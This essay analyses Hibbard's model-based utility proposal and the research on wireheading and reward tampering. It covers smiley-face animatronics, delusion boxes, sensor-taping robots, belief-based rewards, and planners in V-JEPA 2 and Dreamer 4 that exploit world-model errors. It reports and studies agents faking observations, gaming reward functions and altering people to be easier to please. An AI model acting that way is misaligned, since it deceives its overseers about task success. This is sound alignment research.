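An agent that searches for high utility will tend to seek out errors in the binding between its utility function and its learned model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about belief-based rewards, its name for Hibbard's idea. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, which summarizes the agent's history. The paper concludes that the approach works only if the reward function accurately determines from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. Otherwise the agent may "game" the function by entering belief states that it evaluates incorrectly. A binding that is correct in nearly every situation the designers have tested could still fail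 badly if the agent can reach a situation where it is wrong.

### Happy faces and cheap animatronics

The best-known example of a wrong match comes from Hibbard's own earlier proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the resulting recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour. The recogniser does the binding here, because it determines what counts as a happy person.

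*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a system would mostly build huge numbers of cheap animatronics that imitate happy people, rather than make people happy, because this would produce the most positive emotion as measured by the recogniser.

He explains this with three quantities: how many human-shaped objects seem to be showing positive emotion, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary experience, nearly all such objects are people, about two metres tall and morally important, so a recogniser trained on that experience doesn't need to consider size or moral worth. A powerful system that maximises only the number will accept any size and moral worth that allow a higher number. The same resources can make more objects if the objects are smaller, and the smallest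 things that can imitate a smile don't matter morally.

Soares doesn't think designers can solve this by adding rules. If they require real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each rule prevents one method, and the system switches to the nearest one still available. Hibbard's column had proposed measures besides happiness, such as health and wealth, and warned that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. By Soares's argument, extra measures would help only with the quantities they cover.

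Soares also explains why people might not notice the problem in time. In a well-known machine-learning parable, researchers train a program to detect tanks hidden in woodland, and it does very well on photographs held back for testing but fails on new ones. The program had learned to detect the weather, because the pictures without tanks were taken on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so they couldn't expose it. Similarly, he thinks somebody assembling examples of happy and suffering people could easily forget to include a smiling puppet with a low score.

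Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same objection years before, in a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. His version had "tiny little micromachined mannequins" instead of animatronics. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace humans with the mannequins.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) rejected a later version of the objection, in which the galaxy fills up with tiny smiley faces. He wrote that even a simple neural network can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one, and that it is contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference. His first claim is fair, since designers who think of smiley faces can put them in the training examples. The charge of contradiction seems to me to miss the point, because the AI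 may see the difference and still have a utility function that ignores it. That is quite likely in the 2001 design, because the recogniser comes from a simpler machine and the engineers fix it in place before the more intelligent machine exists.

The two-stage scheme strengthens Hibbard's reply. An agent that defines its utility on its own detailed world model will probably have separate structures for people and puppets, because the two behave differently, so a correct match exists. But the matching algorithm still has to find it, and a description made up of photographs of smiling people might fit the puppets just as well.

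Soares's footnote saying that Hibbard has since acknowledged "this flaw" is not quite accurate. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits to a different error, which is that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still calls the smiley-face argument mistaken, and adds that his admission has made it moot. An agent that builds animatronics has matched "happy people" to things that aren't people, whereas one that alters people may have matched the description correctly and found an unwelcome way of making it true. Better binding wouldn't prevent the second failure.

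### Asking simulated people

Hibbard writes in his note that his 2012 conference paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, supersedes the 2001 idea. In the conference paper, simulated people replace most of the descriptions. The first agent has reported a model that includes each person on a list drawn up by the designers, and the acting agent can talk to these simulated people in ordinary language. To score a possible future, the acting agent runs two copies of the model, one with a person as she was at the end of the learning stage and the other with the future in question. The simulated person briefly looks and listens around that future, then rates it from 0 to 1. The utility is an average of everyone's ratings, adjusted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. The rater has to be the person as she was when the agent learned the model, because otherwise the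 agent could gain by changing her. Suppose she would rate her life under some plan at 0.3, but the agent could alter her brain so that she rated the same life at 0.95. The agent would have a reason to do so if the altered woman did the rating. The original woman would instead see a future in which somebody has tampered with her brain, and she would probably rate it lower than 0.3. The list of people also stays fixed, so that the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please.

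This avoids much of the binding problem. The agent asks its question through the same channel of speech and pictures that the surrogates used with the real person, so nobody has to locate happiness or health among the program's variables. Hibbard writes in his book that people don't know how to understand human behaviour by examining such a model, and that he knows of no way to extract human values from it except through its interface.

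Another reason Hibbard prefers ratings to descriptions is that people describe their own values badly. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. But this is also a reason to be wary of the ratings, since an accurate simulation of such a man would be just as easy to mislead. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out individual inconsistencies, which would work for random errors but not for errors that most people share.

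Hibbard acknowledges that the simulated people visualise a future rather than live in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He offers no proof that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that every sane person would rate human extinction close to the minimum, so the agent would not cause it as a side effect. That follows if the model correctly predicts which actions lead to extinction and the raters recognise extinction when they see it.

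Less obvious harms are harder to rule out. Soares, discussing systems that infer what people want from observations, gives the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life and report that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, he may prefer the second outcome. Hibbard's raters are better placed than this operator because they can explore the simulated world for themselves, but they would have to think of looking for the friend during a short visit. They also judge by sight and sound, much as the 2001 recogniser did, so they will give a high rating to a future that looks and sounds good for the length of the visit.

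## Does basing utility on a model stop an agent from deceiving itself?

An agent that has found the right variable in its model may still be able to overwrite its own observations. Hibbard argues that it won't want to. He supports this with two small worked examples and a general reason drawn from them, but acknowledges as a limitation that he has no proof for any broad class of agents. The examples hold up, though the second needs a qualification. The general reason needs narrowing because it conflates the claim that a model-based agent gains nothing from false observations with the claim that it will want true ones.

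### The first example

The first example uses the small test world from the learning stage, in which the agent reads s and v but never sees r, and a random flip reverses the new value of s with probability 0.01 at each step. As long as no flip occurs, the world repeats the same seven steps:

| Step | s (observed) | r (hidden) | v (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |
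| 3 | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | true | false |
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true |

The agent controls four true-or-false switches, a, b, c and d. Setting b to true replaces both readings with c and d, whose values the agent chooses, so b, c and d form a simple delusion box. Switch a is a guess at r, and utility is 1 when a equals r and 0 otherwise. No switch affects s, r or v themselves.

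The proof assumes that the agent has learned the correct rules. Hibbard's search for rival rules covered 1,458 settings: three logical operations, three variables that could receive the result, nine pairs of inputs to the operation, nine pairs of inputs to the copying rules and two starting values of r. Two settings reproduced the cycle, and they are the same rules with the operation's inputs swapped. The search leaves out the random flips, so the agent still has to estimate their probability, 0.01, from its observations.

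An agent that leaves its readings alone can guess correctly every time, because the current value of r is the value s had one step earlier, which the agent has just read. Its utility is therefore 1 at every step.

If it overwrites its readings, it has to calculate r from the last true reading and the rules, and any flip it didn't see may spoil the result. Some flips cancel out on the way, and over seven blind steps only four of the seven possible flips affect the value the agent needs. Its guess is right if an even number of the relevant flips occurred. With n relevant flips, each of probability 0.01, the chance of this is (1 + 0.98^n)/2:

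| Blind steps | Relevant flips | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 7 | 4 | 96.1% |
| 70 | 40 | 72.3% |
| 700 | 400 | 50.0% |

Overwriting the readings lowers the agent's expected utility, so it leaves b set to false. An agent with utility 1 whenever the first reading was "true" would set b to true. In the long run s is true half the time, so this agent would average a utility of 0.5 per step with unaltered readings and 1 with overwritten ones.

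The proof requires only that blindness lower the agent's utility, and in this world the loss is small. A single blind step lowers utility by 0.01. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, permanent blindness would lower the agent's total utility by about 0.5 out of a possible 10. If its utility also gave some weight to saving power, the agent might well switch off its sensors.

### The second example

In Hibbard's second example, utility depends on a variable the agent can observe, unlike in the first. This variable, s, keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value, which may be the same as the old one. The agent's one reading shows s unless the agent overwrites it. Utility is 1 when the agent's guess at one step matches "the environment variable that is observed" at the next.

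Under this description, an agent could try to match its guess to its own reading. It could then guess "true", set the next reading to "true" and score 1 forever. The agent in the example avoids this because, as in the first world, it has learned that s is separate from its reading by overwriting that reading, so the description binds to s.

The agent can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and must guess at random on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its reading, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. The 0.875 figure assumes that the agent sees the current reading before it predicts s. Elsewhere in his paper, Hibbard has the agent act before it observes, which would lower the average to 0.75.

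Hibbard concludes from this comparison that the agent will not self-delude. But he compares it with an agent that is always blind, and the agent needs only one accurate reading every four steps, taken just after s has changed. It could overwrite its reading on the other three steps without losing anything. The example shows that the agent has a reason to look sometimes, but not that it has a reason never to use the box.

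### When true observations are worth having

Hibbard argues that, in general, agents with model-based utility must "sharpen the probabilities" of the hidden states to maximise their utility, and so must keep observing. This fits both examples because they reward guessing, which improves with better information, but many utility functions don't reward guessing.

Take the first world again, but let utility be 1 when r is true and 0 when it is false. Nothing the agent does affects r, and its guess no longer matters. Under Hibbard's formula, the utility of a history is now just the probability that r is true. Suppose the agent puts this at 0.5, and a look would move it to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average after looking is still 0.5. The same holds for any observation the agent might make:

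Σ P(o | ha) · P(r | hao) = P(r | ha), summing over every observation o

The left side is the agent's average belief after looking, and the right side is its belief beforehand. If the agent expected looking to raise its belief on average, it should have raised the belief already. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates a closely related rule with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

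An agent with this utility function is indifferent between looking and being blind, because looking sharpens its probabilities but doesn't increase its expected utility. The guessing agent does benefit from looking, because it can pick whichever answer is more likely. It scores 0.5 blind and 0.9 after a look, a gain of 0.4.

Work on decision-making with hidden states describes the same difference in terms of linear and convex functions. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) notes that expected reward is ordinarily a linear function of belief, so averaging over what the agent might observe gives the same value as not observing, and information alone adds nothing. When an agent still has decisions to make, its best attainable value is convex in its beliefs (the curve bends upwards), a standard property that *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses to help train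 agents. Because of this convexity, the average value after an observation is never lower than the value without it, and is higher only if the observation could lead the agent to act differently.

The robot vacuum cleaner shows how much this can matter. The probabilities are the same as in the earlier example, but the robot now takes a reading before deciding whether to brush.

- If brushing is free, it should brush whatever the sensor reads. The floor ends up clean with probability 0.9, with or without tape on the sensor, so the reading is worth nothing.
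- If brushing costs 0.4, a robot with a taped sensor gets 0.5 whether it brushes or not. One with a working sensor brushes only after a "dirty" reading and gets 0.64, so the reading is worth 0.14.

Hibbard's concern for his dogs fits this pattern. If he learned that they were unhappy, he could do something about it, so accurate news about them is useful to him. The same is probably true of most things designers would want an agent to care about, because they build the agent to affect those things. But at some point, for example near the end of its task, an agent may have no decisions left that depend on what it observes. It could then stop observing just to save a little effort, even though its designers might still want its reports.

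Hibbard himself mentions one exception. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything that happens next and no longer needs observations. If the flips in the first example never happened, the agent could work out its place in the seven-step cycle once and never observe again, without losing utility. The exception also covers environments that are deterministic only some of the time, such as the one in the second example.

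### Why false observations are worth nothing

The claim that a model-based agent gains nothing from false observations is better supported. The formula for average belief holds for observations the agent has faked as well as for genuine ones, if its model correctly represents the faking. The robot knows in advance that a taped sensor is certain to read "clean", so the reading does not change its belief about the floor.

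Everitt and Hutter give a short formal version of the argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state x, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x), summing over every inner state x

The agent has no incentive to change the condition of its sensors, because that condition doesn't appear in the formula. Their setting has one action and one reward, with no later decisions, so the result shows only that the agent gains nothing by faking sensor readings. It doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the sensors working. They report that Hibbard told them privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

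The theorem requires utility to depend only on the inner state. Basing utility on the state of the world doesn't by itself prevent self-delusion, because the world includes the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter describe one such utility function, which equals the reward after it has passed through the agent's sensors. An agent that maximises this function will fix its sensors at the highest reading.

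The binding stage could easily produce a utility function like this by mistake. The vacuum cleaner's model may have one variable for the dust on the floor and another for the dust sensor's next reading. The two almost always agree in normal use, so the matching algorithm could pick the sensor variable as the meaning of "clean". Taping the sensor would then be the best plan again, even though the model is accurate and the agent follows Hibbard's formula exactly when it computes utility.

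If utility depends only slightly on the sensors, the harm is limited. Everitt and Hutter show that if the condition of the sensors can change utility by at most ε, an action's expected utility is within ε of its value with undisturbed sensors. The agent's chosen action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

They also point out that an agent with no incentive to delude itself may still do so by accident, or somebody else may interfere with its sensors. They expect accidents to be rare because self-delusion usually takes deliberate effort. This assumes that the agent has a reason to avoid effort. An action that saves effort and happens to block a sensor would be more worrying.

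#### Utility functions that the agent learns

Self-delusion can also return if the agent learns its utility function from its observations. Everitt and Hutter consider a chess-playing agent that thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent infers which utility function is correct from the reward it receives after its move.

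The sensible choice is the neutral position. But suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second utility function gives a lost position a reward of 1, so the rigged report makes the agent certain that losing is good. The agent then values this plan at 1 because it has made the evidence support the goal that is easier to meet.

Their remedy is to allow the agent only actions for which the probability it predicts for each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. Rigging the sensor breaks this rule, because it makes a reward of 1 certain when the agent's beliefs give it only a one-third chance. They tested the rule in a toy model with five inner states and four sensor conditions, one of which always reported the maximum reward of 3. A reward-seeking agent always chose that condition. Under most settings,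 the restricted agent could choose only actions that left the reward undistorted.

Hibbard's agent doesn't face this problem as long as its designers' procedure fixes the utility function before the agent starts to act on it. If later observations could change what "John Smith's health" refers to, the agent could gain by arranging those observations.

#### Changing the utility function instead

Hibbard proves that an agent with no use for the delusion box won't rewrite its utility function to make the box useful if the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every possible rewrite by its current utility function, and by that standard no rewritten program can do better than the current one, which already picks the best action.

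Hibbard notes that the proof applies to any utility function, so it gives no particular support to model-based ones. A reward-seeking agent that keeps its utility function will still use the delusion box. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reaches a similar result and also cautions that it leaves open whether the agent will alter the observations that feed into its utility function.

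The third assumption suggests a partial remedy for the indifference described above. A designer could have the agent leave its sensors alone unless interfering with them was strictly better. The agent would then keep observing when the two options were exactly tied, but it would still blind itself for even a tiny benefit.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and three colleagues, observes that Hibbard had shown only "in specific cases" how model-based utility avoids the delusion box. This description is fair and close to Hibbard's own. The paper then analyses the agent's incentives more generally, using a small gridworld as its example.

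The agent moves around a board and can push a diamond or a rock into a goal area. It sees only the four squares above and to its right, and it gets a reward for each diamond in its most recent view of the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

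The paper analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In the gridworld, the path runs from the action to the way the camera represents the board, then to the observation and the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the camera. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

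When the agent and the reward function use the same observations, the agent has some incentive not to fake them, because a view full of fakes makes it harder to find real diamonds. It loses that incentive if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can then cover that camera and keep its own view clear.

#### Belief-based rewards

The paper's version of Hibbard's proposal computes the reward from the agent's belief state. If the agent's model tracks where the real diamond is, the agent knows that stepping on the special square only adds a picture. Stepping there therefore changes neither its belief about the diamond's position nor its reward.

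Under this solution, the diagram still has a path from tampering to reward, because observations affect beliefs and beliefs now determine the reward. Whether tampering increases the reward depends on what the agent comes to believe when it tampers and how much reward the reward function gives that belief. The paper therefore attaches two conditions to the solution.

The first requirement, already discussed in connection with binding, is that the reward function must read the belief state correctly. The second is that the belief state must track progress on the task. A belief state summarises past actions and observations, so it can't contain anything that they don't reveal. And if the designers train the model only to predict observations, training does nothing to make the model represent progress on the task unless some future observation might reveal it.

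The gridworld meets the second condition because the agent can clear its lens. The real diamond may come back into view, so a model must track its location to predict observations well. If the pictures were permanent and covered everything, the real diamond would not affect any later observation, and training would not reward the model for tracking it. The agent's beliefs could then be least reliable after the most thorough tampering. Hibbard's most probable program may be less vulnerable, because a rule such as "dust stays put until the brush passes over it" applies at every step, and an exception for taped sensors would make the program longer. This protection is much less certain for a neural network trained on prediction error.

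Belief-based rewards are also a broader class than Hibbard's formula, which averages the scores of possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) computes rewards in the same way from an agent's belief about how far a task has progressed, but it does so to cope with unreliable labels rather than tampering. A belief-based reward can be any function of the belief state, and some of these functions reward ignorance.

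For example, the vacuum cleaner might get a reward of 1 whenever it believes the floor is at least 50 per cent likely to be clean. It starts at exactly 50 per cent. If it waits and takes a reading with the sensor uncovered, there is a 0.45 chance that the sensor will read "dirty" and it will lose the reward, so its expected reward is 0.55. If it tapes over the sensor, its belief can't fall and it is certain to get 1. Brushing would also earn 1, but the robot has no reason to prefer it. The robot therefore gains by taping the sensor rather than taking a reading, even though its model is accurate and the reward function uses its belief correctly.

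With a threshold of 95 per cent, the incentive reverses. Brushing without looking raises the robot's belief only to 90 per cent, so the robot gets no reward. Brushing and then reading "clean" raises the belief to about 98 per cent, so a robot that brushes and looks has a 0.83 chance of the reward. This supports the paper's suggestion that a reward function can encourage an agent to reveal the state of its task by rewarding it only when completion is clear. Such a reward function would also fix the indifference in Hibbard's formula. But the agent will then prefer results it can verify to better results it can't.

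#### History-based rewards

The paper's other solution is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations, which shows whether the agent has followed a particular plan. If some deterministic plan reliably completes the task, designers can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that plan, so it gains nothing by tampering. In the gridworld, the agent would have to take one step up, then steps to the right, and then stop.

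The paper calls this conceptually simple but perhaps impractical, since designers who knew the right plan could program it directly. A useful reward function would detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to work out how to complete it. Such a function is harder to write when the agent can influence how its observations relate to the task.

In principle, history-based rewards can do everything that belief-based ones can, because the belief state is derived from the history. In practice, beliefs have an advantage because they compress a long history into the information the agent uses to plan. The paper doesn't settle which kind is easier to design or train, and suggests that the best reward functions may use both.

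### Tests in running agents

Early demonstrations mostly showed the problem or tested other remedies. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser-based demonstration of reward-seeking agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent change its sensors so that they always report the largest available reward, around 10^16. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) used a simulated world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing the blocks. The paper tested a change in how agents receive feedback, not belief-based rewards.

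Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report a more relevant experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They note that Hibbard and others had proposed judging changes by an agent's current values but hadn't tested the idea in practice. Their agent treats each new experience as a possible change to itself. It simulates further training with and without that experience and scores the two resulting policies with its current estimates of reward and long-term value. It keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score.

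They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. One gridworld, Tomato Watering, closely resembles the delusion box. The agent must water tomatoes, which dry out at random, but the board contains a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The researchers measured true performance by counting the tomatoes that were actually watered. They first gave the agent experience in a version without the bucket, so that it could learn the value of ordinary watering.

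The method stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when it scored policies with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. This supports the central idea of model-based utility, since the agent needed a model of the tomatoes themselves, not just their appearance. But Opryshko and colleagues supplied that model, whereas Hibbard's agent would have to learn it. They did use a learned model successfully in another gridworld, Box Moving, but the exploit there earned the agent a spurious bonus without giving it a false picture of the world. In their version of rocks and diamonds, unlike the one above, the agent can flip a switch that raises the reward for rocks but cannot fake what it sees.

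They also tried removing the check and training agents on a frozen reward model fitted to the earlier safe experience. In five of the seven tasks, these agents matched agents trained on the true reward, but performance collapsed where the reward model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed. The agent could exploit mistakes in the function that evaluated its observations, so it did not need to falsify the observations themselves.

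## What do working systems that learn a world model first show?

Several recent systems learn a world model first and are given a goal afterwards, the order Hibbard proposed. Their builders chose this order mainly for practical reasons, since video is plentiful but recordings of robots working for a reward are scarce. The systems therefore don't test whether the scheme prevents self-delusion, but they do show how engineers attach a goal to unlabeled hidden states, how well the result works, and what a planner does with a model's mistakes.

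### A photograph as the goal

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system from Meta, V-JEPA 2-AC, that controls a robot arm. It has two training stages, and the goal arrives in a third:

1. The researchers trained an encoder, a neural network that turns images into arrays of numbers, on over a million hours of internet video. They masked parts of each video, and the network learned to predict the encodings of the missing parts. This stage involved no actions and no goals.
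2. They froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control. It takes the encoded frames so far, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.
3. To set a task, somebody supplies a photograph of the finished scene. The frozen encoder encodes it, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it.

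The second stage resembles Hibbard's first agent, which learns from a record of what others did and takes no actions itself. In the third stage, the planner minimises

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the encoding of the current camera frame, s is the arm's position, P(a; s, z) is the predicted encoding after the actions a, and z_g is the encoded photograph. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two encodings. The planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many random actions, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. The arm carries out the first action, then the system takes a new picture and plans again. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds.

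The researchers ran the same network on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns to copy demonstrated actions. Each figure averages the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
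| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Placing an object includes grasping it, yet placing has the higher success rate. With so few trials, a difference of this size may be due to chance or details of the set-up. For the placing tasks, the planner was also given two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and it moved from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps.

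A successor, described in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), works without the extra photographs. The researchers kept a newer version of the encoder frozen and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. With one photograph of the final scene, the largest model succeeded at 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place trials. π0.5, which takes its instructions as text, succeeded at 53 per cent of pick-and-place trials but none of the lifts. The researchers treat its results as context rather than a fair comparison, because the two systems differ in training and in how they receive their goals.

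Hibbard proposed that an agent should start pursuing its goal once its prediction errors fall below a threshold. The RoboJEPA results suggest that a threshold strict enough for one goal may be far too loose for another. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fell steadily as training computation increased, and that models with lower error generally planned better. But in simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, while none could push an object towards a target until about 10^22.

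How far ahead a model is trained to predict also matters. For models trained to predict only two steps ahead on their own outputs, success at reaching around an obstacle depended only weakly on training, and small models often beat large ones. Training on ten-step predictions restored the trend.

### What the photograph replaces

V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame as a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 numbers in all. None of them has a label such as "cup", so binding a utility function to the cup would require finding the numbers that represent it. A photograph of the goal avoids this search because the encoder converts it into the same kind of grid.

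The disadvantage of a goal image is that the planner tries to match everything in it. A person who wants the cup on the shelf probably doesn't care where the arm ends up, but the planner will also try to match the arm's position in the image. RoboJEPA's pushing task used the same arm position at the start and in the goal image, so that only the object's position differed.

A photograph also can't express a goal that a camera wouldn't show, such as whether a closed box is full. Because the photograph specifies an observation, a good enough picture of the finished scene, held in front of the lens, would satisfy the goal as well as the scene itself. The arms in these experiments avoid this self-delusion in practice because they have no such picture within reach and no experience of using one, but their goal gives them no reason to avoid it.

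Closeness to the goal photograph can be a poor measure of progress even without prediction errors. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that represents a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of patches. It succeeded at 86.1 per cent of a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder family behind RoboJEPA. A better predictor alone raised V-JEPA 2.1's rate to 58.3 per cent. The researchers also computed the distance to the goal from real camera images, which removes the predictor's errors. This distance tracked the gripper's actual distance from its target less closely for the patch-based models than for Slot-JEPA. Part of the patch-based models' failure therefore came from how they scored states rather than from prediction errors.

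A goal stated in words would be closer to what Hibbard intended. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and adds a small network that, given a sentence and the model's current state, outputs a target state for the planner. This is a learned form of binding, although it binds the sentence to a whole state rather than to one variable.

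Before adding language, the researchers had to repair the model. On a task called SLIM, in which little of the picture changes, the original model succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. Neither the pusher nor the objects it was supposed to push could be recovered from the model's internal state, so a description of them would have had nothing to match. The researchers then also trained the model to infer the action taken between two successive states. This made it keep track of what the actions affected, and success rose to about 35 per cent. Hibbard expects an agent to learn a model that contains the things its designers describe, but the original model here, which was trained to predict, had left them out.

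### A reward predictor as the goal

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, plays the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it touch the game during training:

1. They trained one network to compress the video and then a second, the world model, to predict the compressed frames from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
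2. They added two small networks, called heads, that read the world model's internal state. One imitates the players' actions, and the other predicts the reward for a given task. The rewards came from the game's record of events, such as a player crafting a tool, and covered 20 tasks. The world model continued to train on video during this phase.
3. They froze the world model and improved the agent by reinforcement learning on imagined games. The model generated what would happen, the reward head scored it, and only the agent's choice of actions and its estimates of future reward changed.

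The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for an agent built by adapting a general vision-language model to the same data. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its games. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but no earlier agent had obtained one by learning only from recordings.

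Two design details keep the goal from distorting the model. First, the reward and action heads can read the world model's state, but the model's predictions can't use the part of the network that receives the task, so the predicted future depends on what the agent does and not on what it is trying to achieve. Second, the researchers drew half of the data for the later phases from stretches of play in which somebody completed a task, but trained the model's predictions only on the other half. They did this to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A model trained on the successful stretches would learn that tasks tend to succeed, and an agent that learned both its model and its goal from them could easily become overconfident.

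Dreamer 4 is closer to Hibbard's scheme than the photograph is, because its reward depends on the model's internal state, making it a belief-based reward in the terms used earlier. But no one defines a diamond for the model. The reward head learns whatever features of the internal state correlate with reward in human play, and it can settle on a wrong match just as a binding algorithm can. Minecraft also provides unusually good labels because the game records exactly what each player has made, whereas a designer who wanted a robot to care about John Smith's health would have no such record.

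The model's memory is also limited to the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. A belief-based reward can't respond to anything the model has lost track of.

One experiment supports Hibbard's claim that an agent needs a record of actions as well as observations, but suggests that the record can be small. Hafner and colleagues gave the model all the video but the matching actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how accurately the model predicted the results of actions, this produced 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that came from using all the actions. With actions for only 10 hours, the figures were 53 and 75 per cent.

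### What a planner does with a model's mistakes

All of these systems search for actions that score well in an imperfect model. An action can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and a more thorough search finds more actions of both kinds.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's utility correctly depends on the amount of dust, but its model has one flaw. It predicts that dust vanishes when the robot spins at the edge of a rug, when in reality the dust goes underneath. One per cent of the robot's possible plans use this trick. The model scores them at 1, but they are worth 0.2. Another 10 per cent are good plans worth 0.9, and the other 89 per cent are ordinary plans worth 0.5. The model scores all of these correctly, so it is right about 99 per cent of plans. The robot samples some plans at random and follows the one with the highest predicted utility:

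| Plans sampled | Average predicted utility | Average actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Searching helps at first because the robot finds good plans. Beyond about 20 samples, further searching hurts more than it helps, because the robot becomes likely to find the trick, which scores higher than every legitimate plan. The predicted utility keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

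This differs from self-delusion because the robot hasn't tampered with its sensors, and it would discover the mistake if it later saw dust coming out from under the rug. But until then it behaves much like an agent in a delusion box, scoring highly while the floor stays dirty. Hibbard's formula doesn't prevent this, because it takes the probabilities of hidden states from the flawed model.

#### From Doom to robot planners

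In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. The agent had to survive while monsters shot fireballs at it. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a very low temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so an agent could survive without learning to dodge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes this kind of agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

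Raising the temperature added noise to the imagined game, which made the model's mistakes harder to exploit. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), an agent survived an average of 918 time steps in a noisier imagined game, and its skill carried over to the real one. With too much noise, the agent couldn't learn anything, so the researchers had to tune the temperature by trial and error.

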